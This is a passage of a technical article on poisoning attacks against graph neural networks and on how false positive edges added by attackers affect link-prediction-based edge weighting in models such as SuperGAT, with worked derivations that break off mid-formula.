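# Link prediction as a measure of edge quality in attacked graphs, and the effect of false positive training edges

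## Background: how observed edges became labels for edge quality

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes (papers, people, products) and edges that join pairs of them. The model computes a vector for each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, so a wrong edge adds wrong information to that vector. Many GNNs therefore learn to estimate how reliable each edge is. A common way to do this is link prediction, which trains the model to distinguish pairs of nodes that have an edge from pairs that don't. A high score for an edge is then treated as a sign that the edge is sound. The labels come from the graph itself, so nobody has to grade edges by hand, but if an attacker has added edges, those are labelled as correct too.

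### Graphs and message passing

The usual task is node classification. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and each paper's features record which words it contains. A few papers are labelled by topic, and the model has to predict the topics of the rest. The model trains on the whole graph, including the unlabelled papers and their citations, which is called the transductive setting. The citation graphs Cora and Citeseer are standard test cases, as is Polblogs, a graph of political blogs that has no node features.

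Message passing is the step in which neighbours change a node's vector. As Dai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels*, describe it, a layer aggregates the vectors of a node's neighbours and combines the result with the node's own vector. After K layers the vector carries information from nodes up to K edges away. Many models do both at once with a weighted sum:

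$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \rho\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} \alpha_{ij}\, W^{(l+1)} h_j^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ at layer $l$ (at layer 0, its raw features), $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l+1)}$ is a matrix of learned parameters, and $\rho$ is a simple non-linear function. The edge weight $\alpha_{ij}$ scales what node $j$ contributes to node $i$. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most attack studies target, $\alpha_{ij}$ depends only on how many neighbours $i$ and $j$ have, so two neighbours of $i$ with the same number of edges get equal weight even if their features differ.

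Suppose paper A has edges to papers B and C, and all three are about neural networks. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 if it uses the vocabulary of that subject and 0 if it does not. The layer takes a plain average of A's value and its neighbours' values. A, B and C all have the value 1, so A's new value is 1. If an attacker adds an edge from A to D, a genetics paper with the value 0, A's new value drops to 0.75. If A had only one genuine neighbour and the attacker added two such edges, the average would be 0.5, halfway between the two subjects.

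Averaging over neighbours helps on a clean graph because of homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. When homophily is high, most of a node's neighbours share its class, so averaging smooths out oddities in any one paper's wording. Some studies instead compute the share of each node's neighbours that have its label, then average over nodes. An attacker who adds edges between classes lowers homophily under either definition.

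### Poisoning attacks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review with an accompanying software library, distinguish attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack changes the graph after the model is trained, while a poisoning attack changes it before, so the model trains on the altered graph. Poisoning attacks suit node classification because, in the transductive setting, the model trains and predicts on the same graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) made this point in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced Nettack, the standard attack on chosen nodes.

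Nettack takes one target node and looks for the changes that most favour a wrong class over the node's original class, measured by the difference in log-probability. A budget limits how many edges and features the attacker can change. A direct attack changes the target itself, while an influencer attack changes only other nodes and affects the target through message passing. Even a few changes can be noticeable, so Zügner and colleagues also require the altered graph to pass a statistical test of whether its degree distribution still matches the original. Experimenters usually report the strength of Nettack as the number of changes per target. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), for example, tests one to five edge changes per target.

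Metattack has a broader aim, to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write it as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

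$G$ is the original graph, $\hat G$ the poisoned one, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs within the attacker's budget and constraints. $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the classifier performs badly. The attacker does not need to know the victim's model. They train a simplified GCN and backpropagate through all its training steps to estimate, for every pair of nodes, how much adding or deleting an edge between them would hurt accuracy after training. They make the most harmful change that the constraints allow, retrain from the start, and repeat until the budget runs out. Since the attacker lacks the labels of most nodes, the strongest version of the attack uses the simplified model's predictions in their place.

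The size of that budget is the perturbation rate, the number of edges the attacker changes as a share of the original edges. At a rate of 5% on the Cora-ML citation graph, Zügner and Günnemann raised GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, the same rate made GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the node features. Jin and colleagues tested higher rates on Cora, where GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% on the clean graph to 76.7% at a rate of 5% and 38.4% at 25%. Most of the defence studies report results at the 25% rate.

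Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of parameters on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with 25% of its edges modified by Metattack, then tested each set on both graphs. The clean parameters did almost as well on the poisoned graph as on the clean one, while the poisoned parameters did badly on both. So most of the harm came through training, and much less through the bad edges present at prediction time. The experiment used a node classifier, but a model that also trains a link predictor on the same edges gives the attacker a second way to interfere with its training. More recently, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses Metattack's approach of taking gradients through training to poison link predictors themselves.

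### What attackers do to the edges

An attacker can add or delete edges, but only additions create false positive edges. In practice, most changes are additions. About 80% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were additions, and Zügner and Günnemann broke the changes down by class: 71.4% were new edges between nodes of different classes, 9.4% were new edges within a class, 15.3% were deletions within a class, and 3.9% were deletions between classes. Jin and colleagues also found more additions than deletions on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs at every perturbation rate they tried, though the difference shrinks as the budget grows. On Polblogs at a 25% perturbation rate, about 60% of the changes were additions.

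Adding edges also seems to do more damage than removing them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018), adding 6% of edges on Polblogs cut classification performance by more than 23%, while removing edges did less harm. The attack targeted DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from random walks without labels, so the pattern is not limited to GCN.

The added edges mostly join nodes with little in common. This observation goes back at least to *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), which measured the Jaccard similarity between the two nodes of each edge (the number of features both nodes have, divided by the number that at least one has). In the example it analysed, the attacker had added every edge with a similarity of zero. Jin and colleagues compared added, deleted and untouched edges under Metattack at a 5% rate and found that most added edges joined nodes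 with very dissimilar features and different labels.

This regularity is the reason to hope that a link predictor could spot adversarial edges, but it has limits. Joining different classes is not enough to make an attack strong. DICE, a simple baseline that randomly adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them, raised GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0% at the 5% rate, although it had access to all the true labels. Attacks also do not always join dissimilar nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) presented attacks designed against particular defences, and these still mostly added edges. However, against GNNGuard, a defence that weights edges by the similarity of their ends, the added edges joined nodes with very similar features.

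### The link prediction loss

A link predictor assigns each pair of nodes a score $e_{ij}$, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability $\phi_{ij} = \sigma(e_{ij}) = 1/(1+\exp(-e_{ij}))$ that the pair has an edge. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\frac{1}{|E \cup E^-|}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \log \phi_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\in E^-} \log\,(1-\phi_{ij})\Big]$$

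$E$ is the set of observed edges, the positive examples. $E^-$ is a random sample of node pairs without an edge, the negative examples, and $|E \cup E^-|$ is the total number of examples. An observed edge adds little to the loss when its predicted probability is near 1 and a lot when it is near 0. For instance, it adds about 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and about 0.69 at 0.5. The reverse is true for a negative example. Some versions of the loss average the positives and negatives separately, so that the two groups count equally whatever their sizes.

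Sampling negatives is necessary because unconnected pairs vastly outnumber edges. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, but about 3.9 million possible pairs. The modeller chooses how many negatives to sample for each edge. This imbalance also explains why the attacker's deletions hardly matter to this loss. A deleted genuine edge joins the unconnected pairs and could be sampled as a negative, which would be the wrong label. But even if an attacker used a 25% budget entirely on deletions, the deleted edges would make up only about one in 2,000 of the unconnected pairs on Cora-ML. Added edges join the far smaller set of positives, and training uses all or a large part of that set.

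The negative examples have a different fault, whether or not the graph is attacked. Cora-ML has seven classes, so at least one in seven random node pairs shares a class. These pairs are labeled negative because they have no edge, but adding one would not harm node classification. The loss measures only whether an edge is present, so using its output to measure edge quality requires a further assumption.

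### SuperGAT: one score for two purposes

*How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (Kim and Oh, 2022) supplied that assumption and the architecture that later defences built on, SuperGAT. Kim and Oh presented the model at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021. SuperGAT builds on the graph attention network (GAT), which learns a weight for each edge. GAT scores each of a node's neighbours and normalises the scores with a softmax, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. It learns these weights only from the node labels, through the classification loss, with no direct supervision of which neighbours should get more weight. On the citation graphs that Kim and Oh examined, GAT's original form of attention gave every neighbour about the same weight.

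Their remedy was to supervise the attention with the edges. The rationale is that two nodes with an edge between them are more relevant to each other than to other nodes, and that two nodes without one do not matter to each other. Presence or absence of an edge thus becomes a label for importance, and the graph has such a label for every pair. In the version that concerns us most, the scaled dot-product form, the score is

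$$e_{ij} = \frac{(W h_i)^\top (W h_j)}{\sqrt{F}}$$

where $F$ is the length of the vectors $W h_i$ and $W h_j$, and the dot product is large when they are long and point the same way. The model then uses this one number twice. Passed through the sigmoid $\sigma$, it becomes the edge probability $\phi_{ij}$ in the link prediction loss. Passed through a leaky rectifier (a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones) and then the softmax over node $i$ and its neighbours, it becomes the edge weight $\alpha_{ij}$ in message passing. Whatever training does to the probability of an edge, it does to the weight too. The full objective is

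$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda_E \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}_E^{(l)} + \lambda_2 \lVert W \rVert_2$$

with $\mathcal{L}_V$ the classification loss on the labelled nodes, $\mathcal{L}_E^{(l)}$ the link prediction loss at layer $l$ out of $L$, and a last term that keeps the parameters small. The numbers $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part counts. Kim and Oh also offer a mixed form, which multiplies GAT's original score by the dot-product edge probability, so that an unlikely edge loses weight even if the original score is high.

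In the example of papers A, B, C and D, suppose A's score is 3 with itself, B and C, and 0 with the genetics paper D. The softmax gives A, B and C a weight of about 0.33 each and D a weight of 0.016, so A's new value is 0.98. The false edge A–D is still in the graph but has almost no effect on this value. However, it is also in $E$. At a score of 0, it has a probability of 0.5 and adds 0.69 to the loss, about fourteen times as much as A–B. Raising its score can therefore reduce the loss more than raising the score of an edge that already looks likely. If training raised the A–D score to 3, all four weights would be 0.25 and A's value would fall back to 0.75, the same as the plain average.

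The idea worked reasonably well on unattacked graphs. SuperGAT beat GAT on 12 of 17 real datasets, and on the citation graph PubMed its mixed form reached 81.7% accuracy against GAT's 79.0%. But when Kim and Oh raised $\lambda_E$ on four datasets, the model predicted held-out edges better on all four, while its node classification got worse on three and, at the largest setting, on PubMed too. They concluded that optimising attention for link prediction alone is a poor way to learn which neighbours matter. They also described low homophily as noise in the edge labels, and tested its effect on synthetic graphs. So they were already concerned about false positives, though the ones they considered were ordinary cross-class edges rather than edges added by an attacker.

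### Three roles of an edge

A model like SuperGAT uses an observed edge in three ways. It passes one node's vector to another along the edge during message passing, treats the edge as a positive example in the link prediction loss, and scores the edge to decide how much weight it should get.

An adversarial edge between A and D adds input noise, because A receives information from D that it should not have. It also adds target noise, sometimes called label noise, to the training examples, because the loss treats A–D as a correct answer. The model is therefore likely to misjudge the edge when scoring it. The two kinds of noise can reinforce each other. At the first layer, the score depends on raw features, but at later layers it depends on vectors that message passing has already mixed. A's vector then contains some of D's, and D's contains some of A's, which tends to make the two nodes look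 more alike than they did at first.

A link predictor can use observed edges as training examples without also using them as channels for message passing. Dai and colleagues, whose model RS-GNN also learns edge weights from a noisy graph, compute the link predictor's scores from node features alone because they argue that message passing over a noisy graph would magnify the noise. Their predictor therefore has no corrupted channels, but it still takes observed edges as supervision. When a model uses observed edges in both ways, a drop in accuracy after an attack does not show which use caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to corrupt the channels and the training examples separately, or repair one and leave the other corrupted.

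### How many of the positives are false

The perturbation rate slightly overstates the share of false positives, because it counts changes relative to the original edges, while the loss is computed over the edges of the attacked graph. If the attacker only adds edges, at a rate $r$, the false share is $r/(1+r)$. For example, a rate of 25% turns 100 edges into 125, of which 25, or 20%, are false. Deletions lower the share further, because they count toward the perturbation rate but add no positives. If a fraction $a$ of the changes are additions, the share becomes $ar/(1+(2a-1)r)$.

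Jin and colleagues report that Metattack added 981 edges to Cora and deleted 287 at a 25% perturbation rate. The attacked graph had 5,763 edges, so 17% of the positives were false.

| Perturbation rate | Additions only | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 15% | 13.0% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
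| 25% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 14.3% |

*False positive edges as a share of all observed edges, calculated from the numbers of added and remaining edges in Jin and colleagues.*

In these figures, every original edge counts as genuine and every added edge as harmful, but neither assumption is quite right. Real graphs contain mistaken and cross-class edges before any attack, and in the Cora-ML breakdown above, about one added edge in nine joins two nodes of the same class. Even so, at the strongest standard setting, at least four in five positives are original edges.

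*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that the remaining fifth or less is enough to spoil the predictor. It adopts SuperGAT with the scaled dot product as a defence against attacks, and it reads the labels more strongly than Kim and Oh did, taking observed edges as clean and randomly sampled unconnected pairs as adversarial. Under attack, it argues, the positives include unknown adversarial edges, and training on them leads to a sub-optimal solution. Its method, SG-GSR, therefore trains the link predictor on a sub-graph of edges that look genuine. As direct evidence, the paper reports that SuperGAT loses much of its accuracy on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed when it trains on a graph poisoned by Metattack at 25%. But the poisoning corrupts the message channels as well as the positive examples, so the corrupted messages could also explain the loss.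 The architecture gives another reason for doubt. All edges share the matrix $W$, so training cannot raise the score of A–D without also raising the scores of similar pairs, and the genuine edges and the sampled negatives may pull the other way.

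## Theory: what a link predictor learns when some positives are false

Training on an adversarial edge raises its score and the scores of similar pairs, while training on sampled negatives of the same kind lowers them. Calculus shows where these effects balance for an idealised predictor with unlimited data that can give each kind of pair the score that minimises the loss. The balance depends on how many adversarial edges connect pairs of a given kind and how finely the predictor distinguishes between kinds.

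### The best score for a pair

Let $x$ stand for everything the predictor can see about a pair of nodes. A share $p(x)$ of the positive examples fits this description, as does a share $q(x)$ of the negatives. In and colleagues use the balanced version of the link prediction loss. With unlimited data it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_x \Big[p(x)\log \sigma(s(x)) + q(x)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x))\big)\Big]$$

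where $s(x)$ is the score $e_{ij}$ of any pair that fits $x$. Each description has its own term in the sum, so the predictor can minimise the terms one at a time. The derivative with respect to $s(x)$ is zero when $p(x)\,(1-\sigma(s(x))) = q(x)\,\sigma(s(x))$, which gives

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The best score is above zero for pairs that are more common among the positives than among the negatives, and below zero for pairs that are less common. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Negative Sampling in Graph Representation Learning*, proved a slightly more general version, in which training uses $k$ negatives for each positive and the best score is $\log\,(p/kq)$. Changing $k$ shifts all scores by the same amount. *Optimal Embedding Guided Negative Sample Generation for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extended the 2020 paper's framework to knowledge graphs.

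In an attacked graph, the positives are a mixture. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is adversarial, then

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{adv}}(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{clean}}$ describes the genuine edges and $p_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's. This formula is a derivation from Yang and colleagues' theorem, as are the numbers in the example that follows, and neither is an experimental result. The score depends only on the total in the numerator. If adversarial edges make a kind of pair twice as common among the positives, its score rises exactly as much as if genuine edges had done so.

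### A graph with two classes

An example graph has 2,000 nodes, half in each of two classes, and 4,000 genuine edges. Of these edges, 3,200 (80%) join nodes of the same class and 800 join nodes of different classes. The predictor's only input is whether a pair shares a class. About half of random pairs do, so $q$ is 0.5 for both same-class and cross-class pairs. On the clean graph, same-class pairs score $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ and cross-class pairs score $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$, a gap of $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

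An attacker then adds 1,000 cross-class edges, a perturbation rate of 25%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Now 1,800 of the 5,000 positives are cross-class, the scores are 0.25 and −0.33, and the gap is 0.58. If the 1,000 new edges join random pairs instead, about 500 fall within a class and the gap is 1.05.

The softmax turns these gaps into edge weights. If we ignore the self-loop and the activation function, the ratio between two neighbours' weights is the exponential of the gap between their scores. If a node has four same-class neighbours and one cross-class neighbour, the cross-class neighbour's weight is therefore $1/(1 + 4\exp(\text{gap}))$.

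| Edges added to the clean graph | Same-class edges | Cross-class edges | Score gap | Weight of the cross-class neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 800 | 1.39 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 random | 3,700 | 1,300 | 1.05 | 8.1% |
| 1,000 cross-class | 3,200 | 1,800 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| 2,400 cross-class | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 3,200 cross-class | 3,200 | 4,000 | −0.22 | 23.8% |

Without learned weights, each of the five neighbours would get 20% of the weight. So at a perturbation rate of 25%, a predictor trained on the attacked graph still does better than a plain average, although it has lost a little under half of the advantage it had on the clean graph. The learned weighting becomes worse than a plain average only after 2,400 cross-class additions, a rate of 60%.

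The order reverses at a perturbation rate of $hC - 1$, where $h$ is the homophily (the share of genuine edges that fall within classes) and $C$ is the number of classes, assumed equal in size. With two classes and a homophily of 0.55, a rate of 10% is enough. With seven classes and a homophily of 0.8, the attacker would need a rate of 460%, because most random pairs are cross-class and the sampled negatives keep lowering the scores of such pairs. An attacker therefore cannot reverse the order wholesale on a graph like Cora-ML, and would have to concentrate on a narrower set of pairs to do comparable damage.

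### Random and targeted false positives

If the false edges join random pairs, $p_{\text{adv}}$ equals $q$ and the best score simplifies to

$$s^*(x) = \log\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}{q(x)} + \varepsilon\Big]$$

The right-hand side increases with $p_{\text{clean}}/q$, so pairs keep the order they had on the clean graph however many random edges are added, although the gaps between them shrink. In the two-class graph, even 4,000 random edges, as many as there are genuine ones, would leave a gap of 0.62, which is larger than the gap left by 1,000 targeted edges.

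This is an instance of a broader result on corrupted labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the examples labelled positive really comes from the negatives, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled negative really comes from the positives. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, the probability learned from the corrupted labels is a strictly increasing function of the true one. They also show what happens to the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

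$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrupted}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

A predictor that maximises the corrupted AUC therefore also maximises the clean AUC. In the two-class graph, a predictor that ranks same-class pairs first has an AUC of 0.65 when the test compares genuine edges with random pairs. If a fifth of the test edges are random false ones, its AUC falls to 0.62. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that the AUC objective stays consistent when each class's labels flip at a fixed rate.

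A defence that sorts the edges by score and deletes a fixed share from the bottom needs only an intact ranking. Softmax weights also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so random noise distorts them slightly, raising the cross-class neighbour's weight from 5.9% to 8.1%. A defence that deletes every edge below some probability needs a suitable cut-off, but Menon and colleagues show that the right one usually depends on the noise rates, which one cannot recover from corrupted data without further assumptions.

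Targeted edges come with no such guarantee. Suppose pairs of kind $x$ have a higher clean ratio $p_{\text{clean}}/q$ than pairs of kind $y$. The attack reverses their order when

$$\varepsilon\Big[\frac{p_{\text{adv}}(y)}{q(y)} - \frac{p_{\text{adv}}(x)}{q(x)}\Big] > (1-\varepsilon)\Big[\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}{q(x)} - \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(y)}{q(y)}\Big]$$

The left side is large when the attacker's edges are concentrated on a kind of pair that is otherwise rare. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) analyses labels that flip with a probability that depends on the example. It proves that the ranking survives such noise under certain conditions, though not in general. For an attacker who only adds edges to a sparse graph, the conditions amount to joining plausible pairs at least as often as implausible ones. Nettack and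 Metattack mostly do the opposite, so the proof does not rule out a reversed ranking under these attacks, though a reversal is not certain.

Small numbers of flips also matter because graphs are sparse. In the two-class example, 800 of the million cross-class pairs (0.08%) have an edge before the attack. The attacker's 1,000 added edges flip only 0.1% of the cross-class labels, but they more than double the share of these pairs with an edge.

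In that example the order held until 2,400 additions because the predictor could not distinguish between cross-class pairs, so the effect of the attack was spread over all of them. Suppose it can also recognise a particular tenth of the cross-class pairs, such as those between two subfields. Before the attack, 80 genuine edges join such pairs. If the attacker adds all 1,000 edges there, these pairs make up 21.6% of the positives but only 5% of the negatives, and their score is 1.46, against 0.25 for same-class pairs. If a node has four same-class neighbours and gains one neighbour from this group, the new neighbour would receive 46% of the weight. For this group the order reverses after 240 additions, a perturbation rate of 6%.

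A recognisable pattern in adversarial edges would make them easy to detect if they were labelled correctly. When they are labelled as genuine, the same pattern makes it easier for the predictor to learn that such pairs have edges.

### Unconnected pairs as unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled learning deals with errors among the negative examples, such as unconnected pairs that would make good neighbours. It treats the examples without a positive label as a mixture of positives and negatives, and Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave it a simple theoretical basis. They assume that every labelled example is truly positive, and that the labelled examples are a random sample of all positives. An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples then learns

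$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c \cdot P(\text{positive} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the share of positives that have a label. All the probabilities are too low by the same factor, so the ranking is right. The factor is also easy to estimate, as the average output of the classifier on labelled examples that it did not train on. In a synthetic test with a true value of 0.2, Elkan and Noto estimated it at 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples.

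For a link predictor, the observed edges are the labelled examples and the unconnected pairs are the unlabelled ones. On a clean graph where every edge is useful, the theory would justify treating random pairs as negatives. An attack breaks the assumption that every labelled example is truly positive, and dividing by $c$ does not correct for this. The random-sampling assumption is doubtful even without an attack, because papers do not cite a random selection of the relevant work. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this separate problem of biased sampling among the observed positives.

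The mutual contamination framework used by Menon and colleagues in 2015 allows for errors in both the positive and the negative labels. It fits the two-class graph exactly if a "true positive" is a same-class pair. Half of the random negatives are same-class pairs, so the error rate among negatives, $\beta$, is 0.5. On the clean graph a fifth of the edges are cross-class, so the error rate among positives, $\alpha$, is 0.2, and $\alpha + \beta$ is 0.7. The sum rises to 0.76 after 1,000 random additions and to 0.86 after 1,000 cross-class ones. After 2,400 cross-class additions it reaches 1, and the link predictor can no longer learn to separate positives from negatives because they have the same distribution.

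With errors in the negatives, training can thus tolerate fewer errors in the positives. Menon and colleagues' bound on ranking error contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, which multiplies the effect of any imperfection in the fitted scores. This factor is 3.3 on the clean graph, 4.2 with random additions and 7.1 with targeted ones. The same imperfection can therefore cause more ranking error under the targeted attack, even though the best possible ranking is still correct.

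### How a false positive pulls two nodes together

The same balance appears in the individual training steps. Write $z_A = W h_A$ and $z_D = W h_D$ for the transformed vectors of papers A and D. If an adversarial edge joins them, it contributes $-\log\sigma(z_A^\top z_D/\sqrt{F})$ to the loss. For the moment, let training move the two vectors freely. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes them to

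$$z_A \leftarrow z_A + \eta\,\frac{1-\phi_{AD}}{\sqrt F}\, z_D, \qquad z_D \leftarrow z_D + \eta\,\frac{1-\phi_{AD}}{\sqrt F}\, z_A$$

A training step on a positive example adds to each vector a small multiple of the other. Let $z_A$ be $(1, 0)$ and $z_D$ be $(0, 1)$, and ignore the factor $\sqrt F$. Their dot product is 0, so $\phi_{AD}$ is 0.5. A step of size 0.1 moves them to $(1, 0.05)$ and $(0.05, 1)$, which raises their dot product to 0.1. A negative example subtracts a multiple of the other vector instead, which lowers the dot product.

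Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) sum these pulls and pushes over a whole neighbourhood in *The Importance of Norm Regularization in Linear Graph Embedding*. The pull of each observed neighbour is proportional to $1-\phi$, so it shrinks as the model fits the edge better. This factor is 0.5 for an edge with a score of 0 and 0.05 for an edge with a score of 3. An adversarial edge between dissimilar nodes therefore starts with about ten times the pull of a genuine edge that the predictor already fits well.

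In SuperGAT the two vectors cannot move freely, and the step changes the shared matrix $W$ instead:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\frac{1-\phi_{AD}}{\sqrt F}\; W\big(h_A h_D^\top + h_D h_A^\top\big)$$

If the features record words, the matrix $h_A h_D^\top$ has a non-zero entry for each pairing of a word in A with a word in D. The update strengthens the association between those words, which tends to raise the score of any other pair of nodes where one uses the vocabulary of neural networks and the other uses that of genetics.

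In the two-class graph, 1,800 cross-class positives each pull with a strength of $1-\phi$, and about 2,500 cross-class pairs among the 5,000 sampled negatives each push with a strength of $\phi$. The forces cancel when $\phi$ is $1{,}800/4{,}300$, or 0.42, compared with 0.29 before the attack. A $\phi$ of 0.42 corresponds to the score of −0.33 in the earlier calculation.

### Capacity and memorisation

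The predictor so far has grouped pairs into kinds, but a more flexible one could score every pair separately, so that $x$ identifies a single pair of nodes. In the attacked two-class graph, each observed edge is one of 5,000 positives. If the negatives are drawn uniformly from all 1,999,000 pairs, the best score for every observed edge is $\ln(1{,}999{,}000/5{,}000)$, or 5.99, whether or not the edge is genuine. These scores fit the training data perfectly but carry no information about edge quality, so all five neighbours in the example get a weight of 20%, the same as with no learned weights.

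SuperGAT and SG-GSR sample negatives only from unconnected pairs, so no negative example directly lowers an observed edge's score. A predictor that could set each pair's score independently would have no finite best score for these edges and would keep raising their scores throughout training. Their probabilities would all approach 1, but their scores could still differ. Scores of 6 and 9 both give probabilities above 0.99, yet the softmax gives the second edge twenty times the weight of the first. These differences would come from the starting values and the course of training, since the loss is nearly the same for both scores.

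The choice of negatives can also fill the weights with information about something else. Some embedding methods draw negative nodes in proportion to their degree. For this case, *Structure-Preference Enabled Graph Embedding Generation under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the best score as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}\,\mathcal{D}}{d_i d_j} - \log k$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the strength of the observed connection, $\mathcal{D}$ is the sum of all these strengths, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees of the two nodes. If every observed edge has a strength of 1, the softmax weight of neighbour $j$ is proportional to $1/d_j$. An adversarial edge to an obscure paper would then get more weight than a genuine edge to a famous one.

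How close real predictors come to this extreme has to be measured. Gao and colleagues show that limiting the vectors to $d$ dimensions does not rule it out. They prove that, in a graph where every node has $d$ edges, $d$-dimensional vectors can fit any assignment of positive and negative labels to those edges. Many large graphs have an average degree below 20, while embedding methods commonly use 100 to 400 dimensions. In their experiments on three social-media graphs, performance on new data began to fall after 5 to 20 passes through the training data when regularisation was weak. Keeping the vectors' norms small prevented this. They attribute the success of common embedding methods largely to early stopping, which also keeps the norms small.

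Their proof lets each node have any vector, whereas SuperGAT must compute its vectors from node features. This is a restriction, since two papers with identical words must get identical first-layer scores, but it may not be a tight one. Kim and Oh normally use eight attention heads (parallel copies of the scoring mechanism) with eight output features each. For papers with 1,000 possible words, the first layer would have 64,000 parameters, far more than the 5,000 edges in the example.

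Stopping training early could help the defender if the predictor learns true edges before false ones. Methods for learning with noisy labels often rely on networks fitting clean examples first. *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reviews one earlier example, Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other. Random false edges have little in common, so a predictor would probably have to memorise them one by one. But the false edges in the crowded subfield attack from the two-class example form a pattern that even a predictor of modest capacity could learn early, so stopping early might not keep them out.

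### Finite data, other losses and the dot product

The calculation assumes unlimited data. Yang and colleagues also derived the expected squared error of a fitted score when there are $T$ positive examples:

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{p(x)} - 1 + \frac{1}{k\,q(x)} - \frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

For cross-class pairs in the clean two-class graph, with $T = 4{,}000$ and $k = 1$, the typical error is about 0.035, which is negligible next to the gap of 1.39. The error grows quickly as a kind of pair becomes rarer, because $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ appear in the denominators. For single pairs the approximation fails, because training never samples most of them. A predictor that makes very fine distinctions therefore has noisier scores, as well as being more exposed to concentrated attacks.

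The calculation also leaves out the classification loss, which acts on the same scores. If a false neighbour makes the model misclassify a labelled node, the classification loss pushes that neighbour's weight down, opposing the link prediction loss. But an edge far from any labelled node gets this correction only indirectly, through changes to $W$. The outcome also depends on $\lambda_E$, which sets how much the link prediction loss counts.

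Regularisation keeps $W$ small, which discourages memorisation but also makes the neighbours' weights more equal. The score contains $W$ twice, so halving $W$ divides every first-layer score by four. On the clean two-class graph, this would reduce the score gap from 1.39 to 0.35 and raise the cross-class neighbour's weight from 5.9% to 15%. Kim and Oh also use dropout and early stopping, and can train on a random subset of the edge examples at each step, so training may stop before the predictor reaches its optimum.

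The activation function narrows the gaps further because it shrinks negative scores before the softmax. If it multiplies them by 0.2, the cross-class neighbour's weight is 11.5% on the clean graph and 15.5% after the targeted attack. The number of negatives also matters, since a larger $k$ pushes more scores below zero. The self-loop lowers the cross-class neighbour's weight by giving the node itself a share. Its score is the squared length of the node's own transformed vector divided by $\sqrt F$, so it is never negative and could take much of the weight from all the neighbours.

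The dot product imposes a limit of its own. Any two nodes satisfy

$$e_{AA} + e_{DD} - 2e_{AD} = \frac{\lVert z_A - z_D\rVert^2}{\sqrt F} \ge 0$$

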